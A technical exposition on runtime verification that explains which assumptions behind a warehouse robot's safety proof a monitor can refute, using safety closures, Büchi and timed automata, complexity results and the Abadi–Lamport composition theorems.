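Since u can be extended to a trace that satisfies the assumption and to one that violates it, u is neither good nor bad. The same is true of every prefix, so every prefix is ugly. The assumption's closure is the set of all traces and its interior is empty, so its boundary is again the set of all traces. In both continuations of u, the robot sends no second request while the first is open, so knowing that it behaves this way does not help the monitor. Amjad and colleagues use a similar argument to show that no monitor is useful for a request–answer rule of this kind.

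| Assumption | Refutable | Confirmable | Monitorable | Safety closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measured speeds at most 2 m/s | always | never | yes | the assumption itself |
| 2. Answer within 3 steps | always | never | yes | the assumption itself |
| 3. Answer eventually | never | never | no | all traces |

If a request has been open for an hour, assumption 2 has long been false, but assumption 3 is still undecided because the operator may be slow or may never answer. A monitor for assumption 2 therefore can't determine whether assumption 3 holds.

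A small change to the formula can make the request–answer rule monitorable without making it any more useful. Havelund and Peled cite a version which adds that no two consecutive observations both contain a request:

□((request → ◇ answer) ∧ ¬(request ∧ ○ request)).

This version is monitorable, because two requests in a row would refute it and could follow any finite trace. Its safety closure is just "no two requests in a row", so a monitor for it checks nothing about answers. Writing the closure out in words is useful even for a refutable assumption. Assumptions about the environment can also make a property monitorable, but then the verdicts depend on those assumptions too.

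### Joining assumptions with "and" and "or"

A proof usually needs all its assumptions at once, so we need to know whether their conjunction is monitorable. If two properties are monitorable, so are their conjunction, their disjunction and their negations. For the conjunction, Amjad and colleagues extend an arbitrary prefix until it is good or bad for the first property. If it is bad, it is also bad for the conjunction. If it is good, they extend it further until it is good or bad for the second property, and it is then good or bad for the conjunction too. The argument works only for finitely many properties. "At least i resets occur" is monitorable for each number i, but the conjunction of all these properties requires infinitely many resets, which is not monitorable.

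A prefix refutes "A or B" exactly when it refutes both A and B, so the closure of the disjunction is the union of the two closures. If either part is never refutable, the disjunction is never refutable. The disjunction can also be never refutable when each part is sometimes refutable. For example, the first observation can refute either "the robot starts on its dock and the signal always comes back" or "the robot starts away from its dock and the signal always comes back", but not both. Their disjunction is "the signal always comes back", which no prefix can refute.

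A prefix that refutes either part of a conjunction refutes the whole, but some prefixes may refute the whole without refuting either part alone. If both parts are safety properties, monitoring them separately can delay detection but not prevent it, because any trace that violates the conjunction violates one of the parts, and the monitor for that part will eventually detect the violation. If the parts are not safety properties, separate monitors can miss violations altogether, as with the two liveness properties whose conjunction is "nobody runs".

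Suppose one team assumes that a fire door eventually stays open for good, ◇□ open, and another assumes that it eventually stays closed for good, ◇□ ¬open. Neither assumption is ever refutable alone, since after any prefix the door could still end up permanently open or permanently closed. But no trace satisfies both, so even the empty prefix refutes their conjunction. Contradictory assumptions imply anything, including that the robot never hits a person, yet two separate monitors would never report a problem. Testing the conjunction reveals the contradiction before the robot starts work.

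Whether assumptions conflict can also depend on what happens during the run. Suppose one assumption is that the radio signal always comes back, and another is that it never comes back after a shutdown command. No finite trace can refute the first, and only a signal after a shutdown command can refute the second. Together they imply that nobody ever gives a shutdown command, so giving one refutes the conjunction, although it refutes neither assumption by itself.

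Monitorability helps narrow down which assumptions can conflict in this way. If two assumptions are each never refutable and at least one of them is monitorable, their conjunction is never refutable either. Let A be the monitorable one. Any prefix has an extension that is good or bad for A, and this extension must be good because A has no bad prefixes. The other assumption has no bad prefixes either, so some continuation of the extension satisfies it, and that continuation also satisfies A. So "a reset eventually comes" can never conflict with another assumption that is never refutable, though it can still conflict with a refutable one, such as "no reset ever comes".

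The designers can test the whole conjunction of assumptions instead of every combination, because a prefix that refutes some of the assumptions together also refutes all of them together. But a verdict against the conjunction may not show which assumption is false. After a shutdown command, for example, the designers know only that one of their two assumptions about the radio must fail, so it makes sense to keep the separate monitors as well.

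In the warehouse, assumption 2 implies assumption 3, so the conjunction of all three assumptions is equivalent to assumptions 1 and 2 together. This conjunction is always refutable, even though assumption 3 alone is never refutable. If the designers drop assumption 2 because no operator can promise to answer within three seconds, the closure of assumptions 1 and 3 together is assumption 1 alone, so a monitor would never detect an operator who has stopped answering for good.

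## Running the test by automaton

A program can compute an assumption's safety closure and apply the test if the assumption is written as a temporal-logic formula or a finite automaton. The program uses *Büchi automata*, which have finitely many states, some of them accepting, and move between states as they read a trace. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if some way of reading it visits accepting states infinitely often. In a given state, the automaton may have several possible moves for the same observation, or none. It is *deterministic* if it never has more than one.

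The test allows only finitely many kinds of observation, so the designers first reduce each observation to the facts that matter. For assumption 1, they need only record whether any measured speed is above 2 m/s. Assumptions 4 and 5 can't be reduced this way, because one involves an unknown constant and the other a long-run average. The designers can instead show directly that neither can ever be refuted. Whatever the robot has recorded so far, its wheels may never slip again and every later range reading may arrive, in which case both assumptions hold.

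For the other assumptions about single traces, the program takes four steps:

1. Build a Büchi automaton for the assumption.
2. Delete every state from which the automaton can no longer accept any trace. A state survives if some path leads from it to an accepting state that lies on a loop.
3. Make all remaining states accepting. The automaton now accepts exactly the safety closure.
4. Make the automaton deterministic by keeping track, for each prefix, of the set of all states it could have reached. A prefix is bad exactly when this set is empty.

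If the set contains a state, that state was not removed in step 2, so some continuation satisfies the assumption. If the set is empty, no continuation does. Tracking sets of states is not enough for Büchi automata in general, because it doesn't record which path keeps visiting accepting states. After step 3 all states are accepting, so that information is not needed.

The assumption that a fire door eventually stays open for good shows why step 4 needs sets of states. The automaton for this assumption has a state "waiting" and an accepting state "open for good". Whenever the door is open, the automaton can stay in "waiting" or move to "open for good". It has no move from "open for good" if the door closes. The set contains "waiting" after any prefix, so no prefix is bad. If this assumption is conjoined with the other team's contradictory one, step 2 deletes every state, so the set is empty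 before the first observation.

If no prefix leads to the empty set, there are no bad prefixes and the assumption is never refutable. To check whether the closure equals the assumption, the program combines the automaton from step 3 with one for the negated assumption and searches for a trace that the closure contains and the assumption excludes. If bad prefixes exist and the program finds no such trace, the assumption is always refutable. If it finds one, it can print the trace, as a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever, to give an example of a violation that no monitor would detect.

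### The operator's answers

The automaton for assumption 2, that the operator answers each request within three steps, has five states. Its input is "answer" for any observation that contains an answer, "request" for one that contains a request but no answer, and "quiet" for any other. In the state "3 left", the operator has three more observations in which to answer the oldest open request.

| State | after "answer" | after "request" | after "quiet" |
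|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing open | Nothing open | 3 left | Nothing open |
| 3 left | Nothing open | 2 left | 2 left |
| 2 left | Nothing open | 1 left | 1 left |
| 1 left | Nothing open | Refuted | Refuted |
| Refuted | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

Step 2 deletes "Refuted", because no accepted trace passes through it. The other four states are all accepting, so step 3 changes nothing. The closure is therefore the assumption itself, which means the assumption is always refutable. The automaton is deterministic, so the set in step 4 contains one state until the deadline passes and is then empty. For example, it is empty after "request, quiet, quiet, quiet", which is a bad prefix. The table can serve as the monitor if the first four states output "?" and the last outputs "false". With a deadline of an hour and one observation a second, the table would need 3,602 rows.

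Assumption 3, which has no deadline, needs only two states.

| State | after "answer" | after "request" | after "quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing open (accepting) | Nothing open | Open | Nothing open |
| Open (not accepting) | Nothing open | Open | Open |

The automaton accepts a trace if it returns to "Nothing open" infinitely often. Step 2 deletes nothing, because an answer could still arrive in either state. Step 3 makes "Open" accepting too. The automaton then accepts every trace, because it has a move for every observation, so the assumption can never be refuted. The search for undetectable violations finds the trace in which "request" is followed by "quiet" forever.

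### Monitors with three verdicts

These steps produce a monitor that outputs "false" or "?". To also output "true", the monitor needs a second automaton, as Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015) describe in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*. The monitor runs both automata side by side, one accepting the closure of the assumption and the other the closure of its negation. If the first has no move, the monitor outputs "false". If the second has no move, no continuation can violate the assumption, so the monitor outputs "true". As long as both can move, it outputs "?". They cannot both run out of moves at the same observation, because every continuation either satisfies or violates the assumption.

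For "a reset eventually comes", the first automaton accepts everything and never gets stuck. The second accepts the traces without a reset, so it gets stuck at the first reset, and the monitor outputs "true".

In *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, Bauer (2010) decides whether a property is monitorable by looking for a "?-trap", a state that outputs "?" and has no path to "true" or "false". For an assumption behind a safety proof, designers should instead check which states have a path to "false". The monitor can then also report that refutation is no longer possible when it reaches a state without such a path.

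The result depends on which observations the automaton can read. Diekert and colleagues point out that 33 of the 128 ASCII characters are non-printable. If an assumption is written as a set of printable logs, a monitor that waits for one particular non-printable character is sound and could still reach a verdict from any point, so it meets their definition of a monitor, although it checks nothing of interest. Designers should therefore leave out observations that the robot cannot produce, unless they want to test for them.

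Monitors can be large. Diekert and colleagues turn a Büchi automaton with n states into a monitor with at most 2ⁿ states. The automaton can itself be exponentially larger than the formula it represents, so the monitor can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. According to *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018), no construction can avoid this growth in the worst case. The same paper compares two programs on a benchmark of 97 formulas. For 43 of them, the monitor has a single state that always outputs "?", so no observation can refute or confirm the formula. The programs disagreed on one formula, for which one program built a monitor with one state and the other built a monitor with eight.

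A monitor can also rewrite the formula after each observation instead of using a prebuilt automaton, a technique called *formula progression*. After an observation with a request but no answer, assumption 2 becomes "an answer comes within the next three observations, and assumption 2 holds from now on". The monitor outputs "false" when the formula simplifies to "false". Amjad and colleagues prove that this gives the right verdicts if the simplifier is powerful enough. A weak simplifier can miss a refutation. For example, the two fire-door formulas stay essentially the same after every observation, so the simplifier has to detect that they contradict each other.

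### How hard the test is

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such questions by the memory that a program needs in the worst case. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and EXPSPACE those for which exponential memory is enough. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Diekert and colleagues give these results:

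| Form of the assumption | Always refutable? | Never refutable? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi automaton | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Temporal-logic formula | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

An automaton with 40 states has about a trillion sets of states, but a program can examine them one at a time, storing each in only 40 bits. This saves memory, though not necessarily time.

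For formulas, deciding whether a monitor could ever raise an alarm is harder than deciding whether it would detect every violation. Diekert and colleagues prove this with a short formula about a computer with exponentially large memory. A trace satisfies the formula if it does not begin with what looks like a complete record of a successful computation, or if that record is followed by a set of symbols, repeated forever, that encodes the position of an error in it. If the computer can succeed, a correct record is a bad prefix, because it contains no error and so no continuation satisfies the formula. If the computer cannot succeed, every such record contains an error, so every prefix has a continuation that satisfies the formula. Deciding whether the formula has a bad prefix therefore also decides whether the computation can succeed.

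Earlier papers placed this problem in PSPACE. Bauer repeated that claim in 2010 and presented a proof that monitorability of formulas is also PSPACE-complete. Diekert and colleagues show that the claim about this problem is wrong and treat the complexity of monitorability as open. Bollig gives the same two bounds for monitorability in 2026, so the gap between them appears to remain. This matters little for assumptions, because the complexity of testing refutability is known.

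The worst case need not arise in practice. Bauer shows that monitorability takes only polynomial time to decide for deterministic Büchi automata, such as the two for the operator's answers. Chen et al. report that their tool Monic decided monitorability correctly and quickly in experiments.

### Deadlines in real time

The monitor for assumption 2 counts observations, which works because the robot makes one every second. Many systems instead record an event and its time only when something happens. *Timed automata* read such records using clocks that they can test and reset. One clock is enough for assumption 2. It starts at the oldest unanswered request, and the automaton has no move once the clock has passed three seconds without an answer.

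*Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) proves that a program can decide monitorability for deterministic timed automata, but that no program can do so for all nondeterministic ones. The results differ because a deterministic timed automaton is easy to convert into one for the negated property, while some nondeterministic ones have no such counterpart.

Grosen and colleagues show that, even for nondeterministic timed automata, a program can decide whether some sequence of at most n further events would refute the property. The corresponding question about confirmation is undecidable. Designers can therefore search for a bad prefix by trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The search finds one if it exists and otherwise never ends.

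Bollig proves that a formula of the form "always ψ" is monitorable in real time if ψ refers only to the present and the past. Assumption 2 has this form when written as "at every moment, no request more than three seconds old is still open." Bollig leaves open whether a program can decide monitorability for timed temporal logic as a whole.

A rule from Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, lets designers recognise many refutable assumptions just by reading the formula. A monitor can detect every violation if each "eventually" or "until" without a time limit stands under an odd number of negations. Written with "eventually" only, assumption 3 is

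¬◇(request ∧ ¬◇ answer).

The first ◇ is under one negation but the second is under two, so the formula fails the rule. In assumption 2, the second ◇ has a time limit and doesn't count, so that formula passes.

In real-time monitoring, a verdict can change without any new event. Grosen and colleagues consider the property that a occurs within 10 time units and b does not occur within 20. If a occurs at time 3 and some other event at time 7, the verdict at time 7 is "?". If nothing else happens, the verdict is "true" at time 22. A silent operator produces no events, so a monitor that reacts only to events would not report a missed deadline until the next event arrives. Bollig describes this weakness in fault-detecting automata, which may need timeouts. For deterministic timed automata, a program can compute the earliest time at which each verdict is possible, which determines how long the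 monitor can wait before checking again.

### Bad prefixes that no program can recognise

A world model with real-valued quantities can have infinitely many states, so a monitor can no longer list the states that the system may have reached. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, describe these states with a formula instead. After each observation, the monitor updates the formula and uses a model checker to test whether any behaviour of the model that fits the observations can satisfy the monitored property, and whether any can violate it. If neither is possible, the monitor gives an *out-of-model verdict*, which means that no behaviour of the model fits the observations. In their example, water in a tank starts at 0 degrees and warms by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on, up to a maximum of 100, so a jump from 0 to 50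 degrees in one step would lead to this verdict. However, the formulas can grow without limit, and no model checker can answer every such question about infinite-state models.

For some safety properties, no program can recognise every bad prefix. Suppose the operator can send scripts to the robot, none of which takes input, and the proof assumes that every script sent would eventually terminate if it ran with unlimited memory. Whether a script terminates then depends only on its text, so a prefix that contains a non-terminating script is bad whatever happens later. Every violating trace has such a prefix, so the assumption is a safety property and always refutable.

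If a program could recognise all these bad prefixes, we could use it to find out whether any given script terminates. We would run the script while applying the program to a prefix that contains it. Either the script would stop or the program would report a bad prefix. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every script.

Viswanathan and Kim (2005), in *Foundations for the Run-Time Monitoring of Reactive Systems*, therefore require a monitorable property to be a safety property whose set of bad prefixes is *recursively enumerable*, meaning that some program eventually reports every bad prefix and never reports any other. The program may run forever on prefixes that are not bad. Aceto and colleagues note that only some safety properties are monitorable under this definition. The assumption that every script terminates is not monitorable under it.

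The opposite assumption, that the operator sends only patrol scripts that never terminate, does meet the requirement. A monitor can run a copy of each script and output "false" as soon as one stops. However, the prefix was already bad when that script arrived, and the verdict may come much later. No program can compute, from the text of a script, a limit on this delay that holds for every script that stops. With a finite automaton, the monitor outputs "false" at the observation that makes the prefix bad. A monitor can do the same for scripts if the proof assumes that each one terminates within a million steps and the monitor can run those steps before the next observation.

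## Finding the part of an assumption that a safety proof uses

If an assumption is smaller than its safety closure, there are some violations of it that no monitor can detect. These violations matter only if the proof relies on their absence. Under three conditions it does not, because whatever the designers have proved under the assumption also holds under its safety closure.

To state the conditions, we divide each observation into inputs, which come from the environment, and outputs, which come from the robot. The inputs are people's speeds, whether each range reading arrives, and the operator's answers. The outputs are the robot's movements and requests.

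- The model of the robot accepts every input after every history. For any prefix that the model allows and any infinite series of further inputs, the model has a trace that begins with that prefix and continues with those inputs.
- The assumption restricts inputs only, so two traces with the same inputs either both satisfy it or both violate it.
- The guarantee is a safety property.

Let S be the set of traces that the model allows, A the assumption, C its safety closure and G the guarantee. The result is:

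if every trace in both S and A is in G, then every trace in both S and C is in G.

To prove this, suppose the model has a trace that satisfies C but violates G. Since G is a safety property, the trace has a bad prefix u for G. Since the trace satisfies C, the closure of A, u is not a bad prefix for A, so some continuation of the inputs in u satisfies A. The model accepts these inputs, so it has a trace that begins with u and continues with them. That trace satisfies A, because A depends only on the inputs, and violates G, because it begins with u. So G does not hold under A, and the original proof must contain a mistake.

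For example, the rule about resetting the brakes has the closure "no reset before a request". If the designers used the rule to prove that the robot never starts moving under a worker's hands, the proof uses only the rule's closure, not its guarantee that a reset will come.

The closure of a never-refutable assumption contains all traces. If such an assumption restricts only inputs, any safety guarantee proved from it holds without the assumption. Assumption 5, the limit on the long-run share of lost readings, is one example. Assumption 3, that the operator eventually answers each request, needs one more step because requests are outputs. We replace it with the stronger assumption that the operator sends answers infinitely often, whether or not there are requests (□◇ answer). Any guarantee proved from assumption 3 also follows from this one, which restricts only inputs and is never refutable.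 A safety guarantee proved from assumption 3 therefore holds even if the operator never answers.

Designers should not delete never-refutable assumptions one at a time, though. The result applies to the conjunction of all the proof's assumptions about inputs, and the closure of a conjunction can be smaller than the conjunction of the closures. For example, the two assumptions about the radio signal together imply that nobody gives a shutdown command, and a safety proof could well use that. The first five warehouse assumptions do not interact in this way. Any prefix that respects assumptions 1 and 2 can continue with slow walkers, prompt answers, no wheel slip and no lost readings, so the closure of all five together is just assumptions 1 and 2.

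### The deadline behind "eventually"

If designers still feel that their safety proof needs the operator to answer eventually, the proof probably depends on an unstated deadline.

Suppose the robot has stopped in an aisle and is waiting for the operator to answer a request. Its warning light runs on a battery that lasts 40 steps, and an answer lets the robot drive to a charger. The designers want to prove that the light never goes out while the robot waits. They assume only that an answer comes eventually, because the control room won't promise a deadline. In one possible run, the robot sends a request, gets no answer for 40 observations, is dark at the 41st and gets an answer at the 42nd. This run satisfies the assumption, but the robot was unlit for a second, during which a forklift could have hit it, so no correct proof can exist for this robot under this assumption.

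What the designers need is

□(request → ◇≤40 answer),

which is always refutable. An automaton with 42 states can monitor it. Assumption 2, with its limit of three steps, implies it with 37 steps to spare. The closure is thus only an upper limit on what a proof uses. A monitor for assumption 2 would raise an alarm at the fourth step, long before this guarantee is in danger.

If a tool nevertheless accepts the proof under "eventually", the model probably differs from the robot. It may leave out the battery, so the light stays on. The proof would then also succeed without the operator, and it shows nothing about a robot with a battery. Or the model may contain a line such as "the battery lasts until the answer arrives". That line also limits how long the operator may take, although it looks like a fact about the battery. An easy check is to delete the "eventually" assumption and run the verifier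 again. If the proof now fails, either it was wrong before or one of the three conditions does not hold.

### Where the result comes from

Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, proved the nearest published theorem. They divide what a specification assumes about the environment into a safety part E₁ and a progress part E₂, and what it demands of the system into a safety part M₁ and a progress part M₂. Leaving aside the initial state, they show that exactly the same systems can implement

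(E₁ and E₂) ⇒ (M₁ and M₂)

and

E₁ ⇒ (M₁ and (E₂ ⇒ M₂)).

The progress assumption, E₂, moves to the right, where it supports only the progress guarantee. If there is no progress guarantee, E₂ is unnecessary. Abadi and Lamport add that progress assumptions about the environment seem to be unusual. Specifications often require a system to respond to its environment, but they seldom assume that the environment will act.

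Their theorem has a condition that combines two ideas, one of which is *machine closure*, a term from an earlier paper of theirs. A safety property and a stronger property form a machine-closed pair if the safety property is the closure of the stronger one, so the extra requirement rules out no prefix that the safety property allows. The two radio assumptions don't form such a pair, because adding "the signal always comes back" rules out every prefix with a shutdown command.

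The other idea is *receptiveness*, defined by treating a run as a game between the system and its environment. A property is receptive for one player if every trace in it could result from a strategy that guarantees the property whatever the opponent does. Abadi and Lamport credit the name to Dill, who developed the idea independently of Stark's work on a more general version.

For the environment, the two ideas together mean that if it has respected E₁ so far, it can still satisfy the whole assumption, whatever the system does. This always holds for assumptions about inputs alone, because the environment can choose the remaining inputs regardless of the outputs. It also holds for Assumption 3, because the operator can always answer. The theorem therefore covers some assumptions that mention outputs, unlike the simpler result above.

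Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, derive the closure in a different way. They require the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. They can then replace any assumption by its closure if they add "if the original assumption holds, so does the guarantee" to what the system must do. For a safety guarantee, this addition is redundant, so only the closure remains. They argue that a system could exploit a later violation of the assumption only by predicting it, and that it cannot predict an environment it does not control. They call the conversion "of intellectual interest only" because in practice they write safety assumptions from the start, but it may be more useful to someone who inherits a finished proof and has to decide what to monitor.

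Safety assumptions also make it easier to combine proofs about several machines. Suppose each of two robots guarantees never to enter a junction out of turn, provided that the other never does. Then neither robot will ever enter out of turn, because the first to do so would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. Now suppose each instead guarantees to give way eventually, provided that the other eventually gives way. Both can wait forever without breaking either specification. Abadi and Lamport use two examples with this structure to show why their rule for combining specifications requires safety assumptions.

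### What goes wrong without the conditions

Suppose that the warehouse has one radio mast, which the robot can knock over, and that in the model no answer arrives after the mast has fallen. The designers assume that answers keep arriving and prove that the robot never knocks over the mast. The proof is valid, but only because every run in which the mast falls violates the assumption. The assumption can never be refuted, and without it nothing stops the robot from driving into the mast. The result does not apply here because the model does not accept some inputs after the mast falls. The designers can avoid this problem by treating the *sending* of an answer, rather than its arrival, as the input. The operator can send answers whether or not the mast is standing, so the model accepts them all and the proof fails.

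A description of the robot can also implicitly restrict its inputs. Suppose that, in the model, the robot must enter a lift again and again if the lift door opens again and again. The robot cannot do this if the door always shuts before the robot can react, so the model has to exclude such doors. Abadi and Lamport make this point about *strong fairness*, the rule that an action which is possible infinitely often must happen infinitely often. The rule is harmless for a complete program, but part of a program cannot guarantee it if the environment can always make the action impossible again before it happens.

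Assumptions about outputs cause a similar problem. Suppose the robot starts at a junction where the right-hand aisle leads to a charger and the left-hand aisle is a trap it cannot leave. Its program may choose either. If the designers assume that the robot eventually reaches the charger, they can prove that it never turns left. The closure of this assumption contains all traces, so it does not rule out a left turn on its own. Abadi and Lamport illustrate machine closure with a similar four-state program. Such an assumption is a claim about the robot, and the designers should have to prove it.

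A safety proof under an assumption carries over to the assumption's closure if every prefix of a trace that satisfies the model and the closure can be continued into a trace that satisfies the model and the assumption itself. This is true even if the assumption mentions outputs or the model refuses some inputs. A program can check this condition on finite models, and the mast and the junction both fail it.

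The result also fails if the guarantee is a liveness property. Suppose the robot waits for an answer before it delivers a shelf. "Every shelf eventually arrives" then holds exactly when the operator eventually answers. The closure again allows every trace, including one in which a request is never answered. The proof of the result fails at its first step because no prefix rules out a later delivery. A guarantee that every shelf arrives within an hour is a safety property, so it needs the assumption that the operator answers by a deadline.

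A guarantee that contains the word "eventually" is not always a liveness requirement in practice. In *Reactive Safety*, Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) describe a coffee machine that must respond to each order by either brewing eventually or reporting a failure at once. It must also stop brewing for good when somebody presses the emergency button. Since somebody could press the button before the coffee is ready, the only machine that always meets both requirements reports a failure after every order. For machines that must accept all inputs, the specification is therefore equivalent to a safety property. This equivalence depends on the button, so it would no longer hold under an assumption that nobody presses it.

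The closure result does not cover guarantees that depend on assumption 6, because that assumption is a condition on probabilities and not a set of traces. Suppose that the robot can hit somebody only after losing three range readings in a row. Under assumption 6, readings go missing independently with probability 0.01, so any given three readings all go missing with probability one in a million. In an hour of 3,600 readings, the chance of a collision is then at most about 0.36%. Without assumption 6, the environment may drop every reading, and this guarantee is lost. Yet no prefix contradicts the assumption outright, because every finite pattern of losses is possible under it.

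If the assumption is a set of traces about inputs, a fixed bound on the probability of an accident does carry over to the closure. Suppose the designers have proved that the chance of a collision is at most 1%, but some environment that satisfies only the closure raises it above 1%. A collision happens at a finite step, so the chance of one by some step n exceeds 1%. Another environment could behave the same way up to step n and then continue so that the assumption holds. Its chance of a collision would also be above 1%, which contradicts the proof.

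A guarantee without a fixed bound may not carry over. Suppose a robot has an even chance of a collision at every step until somebody switches on a beacon, and no chance afterwards. The chance of never colliding is 2⁻ᵀ, which is positive, if somebody switches the beacon on after T steps, but zero if nobody ever does. The guarantee of a positive chance therefore depends on the assumption that somebody eventually switches on the beacon, which can never be refuted at run time.

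### Deadlines and the progress of time

If a system records time-stamped events instead of observing once a second, "the operator answers within 5 seconds" is a safety property only if time advances without bound.

Suppose a request at time 0 must be answered within 5 seconds, and it is followed by events at 4 seconds, 4.5 seconds, 4.75 seconds and so on, each halving the time left before the deadline. None of these events is an answer. The infinite trace violates the deadline, but every prefix still leaves time for an answer, so no prefix is bad. If we exclude traces with infinitely many events in a finite time, every missed deadline is followed by an event with a later time stamp, and the prefix ending with that event is bad.

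*Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) therefore defines safety relative to a condition such as the progress of time. *Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) uses a version in which a property is safe relative to an assumption if every trace that satisfies the assumption but violates the property has a prefix after which no continuation satisfies both. A property that is safe relative to one assumption stays safe relative to any stronger one, but a monitorable property can stop being monitorable when an assumption is added. In a variant of one of the 2020 paper's examples, the property "nobody runs, and the signal eventually stays on for good" is monitorable because a runner could always appear and refute it. Under the added assumption that nobody runs, no observation can settle whether the property holds.

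Henzinger and Saraç also show that every property is safe relative to some assumption. For "the operator answers each request eventually", their construction returns that same property as the assumption, so it doesn't help in checking the property.

The assumption that time progresses is a better choice because it doesn't depend on the operator. It can never be refuted, since a clock that has run slowly so far could still pass any given hour. But designers can reasonably accept it for the real machine, because no physical robot can process infinitely many events in 5 seconds.

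In a model, however, time can stop advancing. Suppose that whenever the simulated robot fails to brake, the simulation takes ever smaller time steps and never reaches the moment of impact. If the designers assume that time advances, they exclude exactly these runs and can "prove" that the robot always brakes. The mast example works the same way, with the operator in place of the clock. Abadi and Lamport call this the real-time programming version of Zeno's paradox in *An Old-Fashioned Recipe for Real Time*, and their solution relies on machine closure and realizability.

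### Consensus protocols

Researchers in some fields routinely separate the assumptions needed for safety from those needed for progress. A consensus protocol lets several computers, some of which may fail, agree on a single value, such as which of two robots may enter an aisle. *Agreement*, a safety property, means that no two working computers ever decide on different values. *Termination*, a liveness property, means that every working computer eventually decides.

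Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied what such protocols must assume about timing. In a synchronous system, the designers know a fixed limit on how long messages take and another on how much the computers' speeds differ. An asynchronous system has no such limits. Dwork and colleagues introduced *partial synchrony*, which lies in between. In one version the limits exist but nobody knows them in advance, and in another they hold only from some unknown moment on. No finite record can refute either version, because however late the messages have been so far, the unknown limit may be larger still, or the unknown moment may not have come yet.

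A protocol that keeps agreement whenever the limits eventually hold must also keep it if they never do. Any violation of agreement would happen at some finite point, and the limits could still begin to hold afterwards, as Dwork and colleagues explained five years before Abadi and Lamport's theorem. The 2007 Dijkstra Prize citation, on the DISC conference website, describes eventual synchrony as a model for algorithms that provide safety at all times, even in completely asynchronous runs.

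Termination does need the timing assumption, because Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system if even one computer may crash. If the robot needs a decision before its battery runs out, eventual timeliness is not enough, and the designers need a limit in seconds.

### Controller synthesis

Software that builds controllers from temporal-logic specifications often assumes that certain events happen again and again. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, base their method on conditions of the form

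(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ),

a format that researchers call GR(1). The p's might include "the aisle is clear" and the q's "the robot is at the loading bay". The effort of building a controller, which they count in symbolic steps, grows with the square of the number of states.

In practice, designers add rules that must hold at every step, such as "the robot never enters an occupied aisle". Guaranteeing deliveries requires the recurring assumptions, because a permanently blocked aisle would prevent delivery. These assumptions do not help guarantee the rule about occupied aisles, provided that the environment can fulfil them whatever the robot does, because an aisle that will clear later may still be occupied now.

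If the environment cannot always fulfil the assumptions, and the software treats the whole specification as a plain "if … then" statement, a controller could enter an occupied aisle and block it for good. It would then meet its specification by making an assumption false, like the robot that drives out of radio range. Abadi and Lamport's condition rules out such specifications because it requires that the system can never force the assumption to be false.

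Designers who have no satisfactory assumption can compute one. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) takes a specification that no system can implement and looks for an assumption that makes it implementable, restricts only the environment, and is as weak as possible. If the specification is a safety property and some assumption about inputs makes it implementable, the closure of that assumption also makes it implementable, because the same controller works under both. The closure is at least as weak as the original assumption, and a monitor can detect every violation of it.

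## Replacing or supporting assumptions that can be checked only in the limit

A safety guarantee rarely needs an assumption that no prefix can refute, but other guarantees often do. For example, we can't guarantee that the warehouse robot will eventually deliver every shelf unless the operator eventually answers each request (assumption 3). No prefix can refute assumption 4, that wheel slip stays below some unstated constant, or assumption 5, that the long-run share of lost readings is at most 1%. For such assumptions, we can let the monitor revise its verdicts instead of requiring them to be final.

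An assumption is *checkable in the limit* if some monitor eventually outputs the right verdict on every trace and never changes it. "A reset eventually comes" is an example. The monitor outputs "violated" until the first reset and "satisfied" from then on, so it ends up right whether or not a reset comes. But an operator who has seen "violated" for a month can't tell whether that verdict is final, because a reset could still come tomorrow.

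### Recurrence and persistence

Assumption 3 is checkable in the limit on one side only. Suppose the monitor outputs "violated" while a request is open and "satisfied" otherwise. The output settles on "violated" if the operator stops answering for good, and keeps returning to "satisfied" if the operator always answers. It therefore settles on "violated" exactly when assumption 3 is false, but the monitor also outputs "violated" during every ordinary wait.

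*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) describes the general pattern. A *recurrence property* contains the traces that have infinitely many prefixes of a given kind, such as prefixes with no open request. The basic example is □◇a, "a happens again and again". A *persistence property* contains the traces for which all but finitely many prefixes are of the given kind, as in ◇□a, "from some point on, a always holds". For a persistence property, a monitor can settle on "satisfied" exactly when the property is true, but if the property is false, the verdict may keep changing forever.

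No monitor is guaranteed to settle on the correct verdict about assumption 3. Suppose one were. We send a request and leave it unanswered until the monitor outputs "violated", which it must eventually do because the operator might never answer. Then we answer and send nothing more until the monitor outputs "satisfied", which it must also do. If we repeat this forever, every request gets an answer, but the monitor never settles on a verdict.

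The *Borel hierarchy* classifies sets of traces by how we can build them from open sets. Its first level consists of the open sets, which are the co-safety properties, and the closed sets, which are the safety properties. The second level consists of the countable intersections of open sets, which are the recurrence properties, and the countable unions of closed sets, which are the persistence properties. For example, □◇a is the intersection of the co-safety properties "a happens at least once", "a happens at least twice" and so on.

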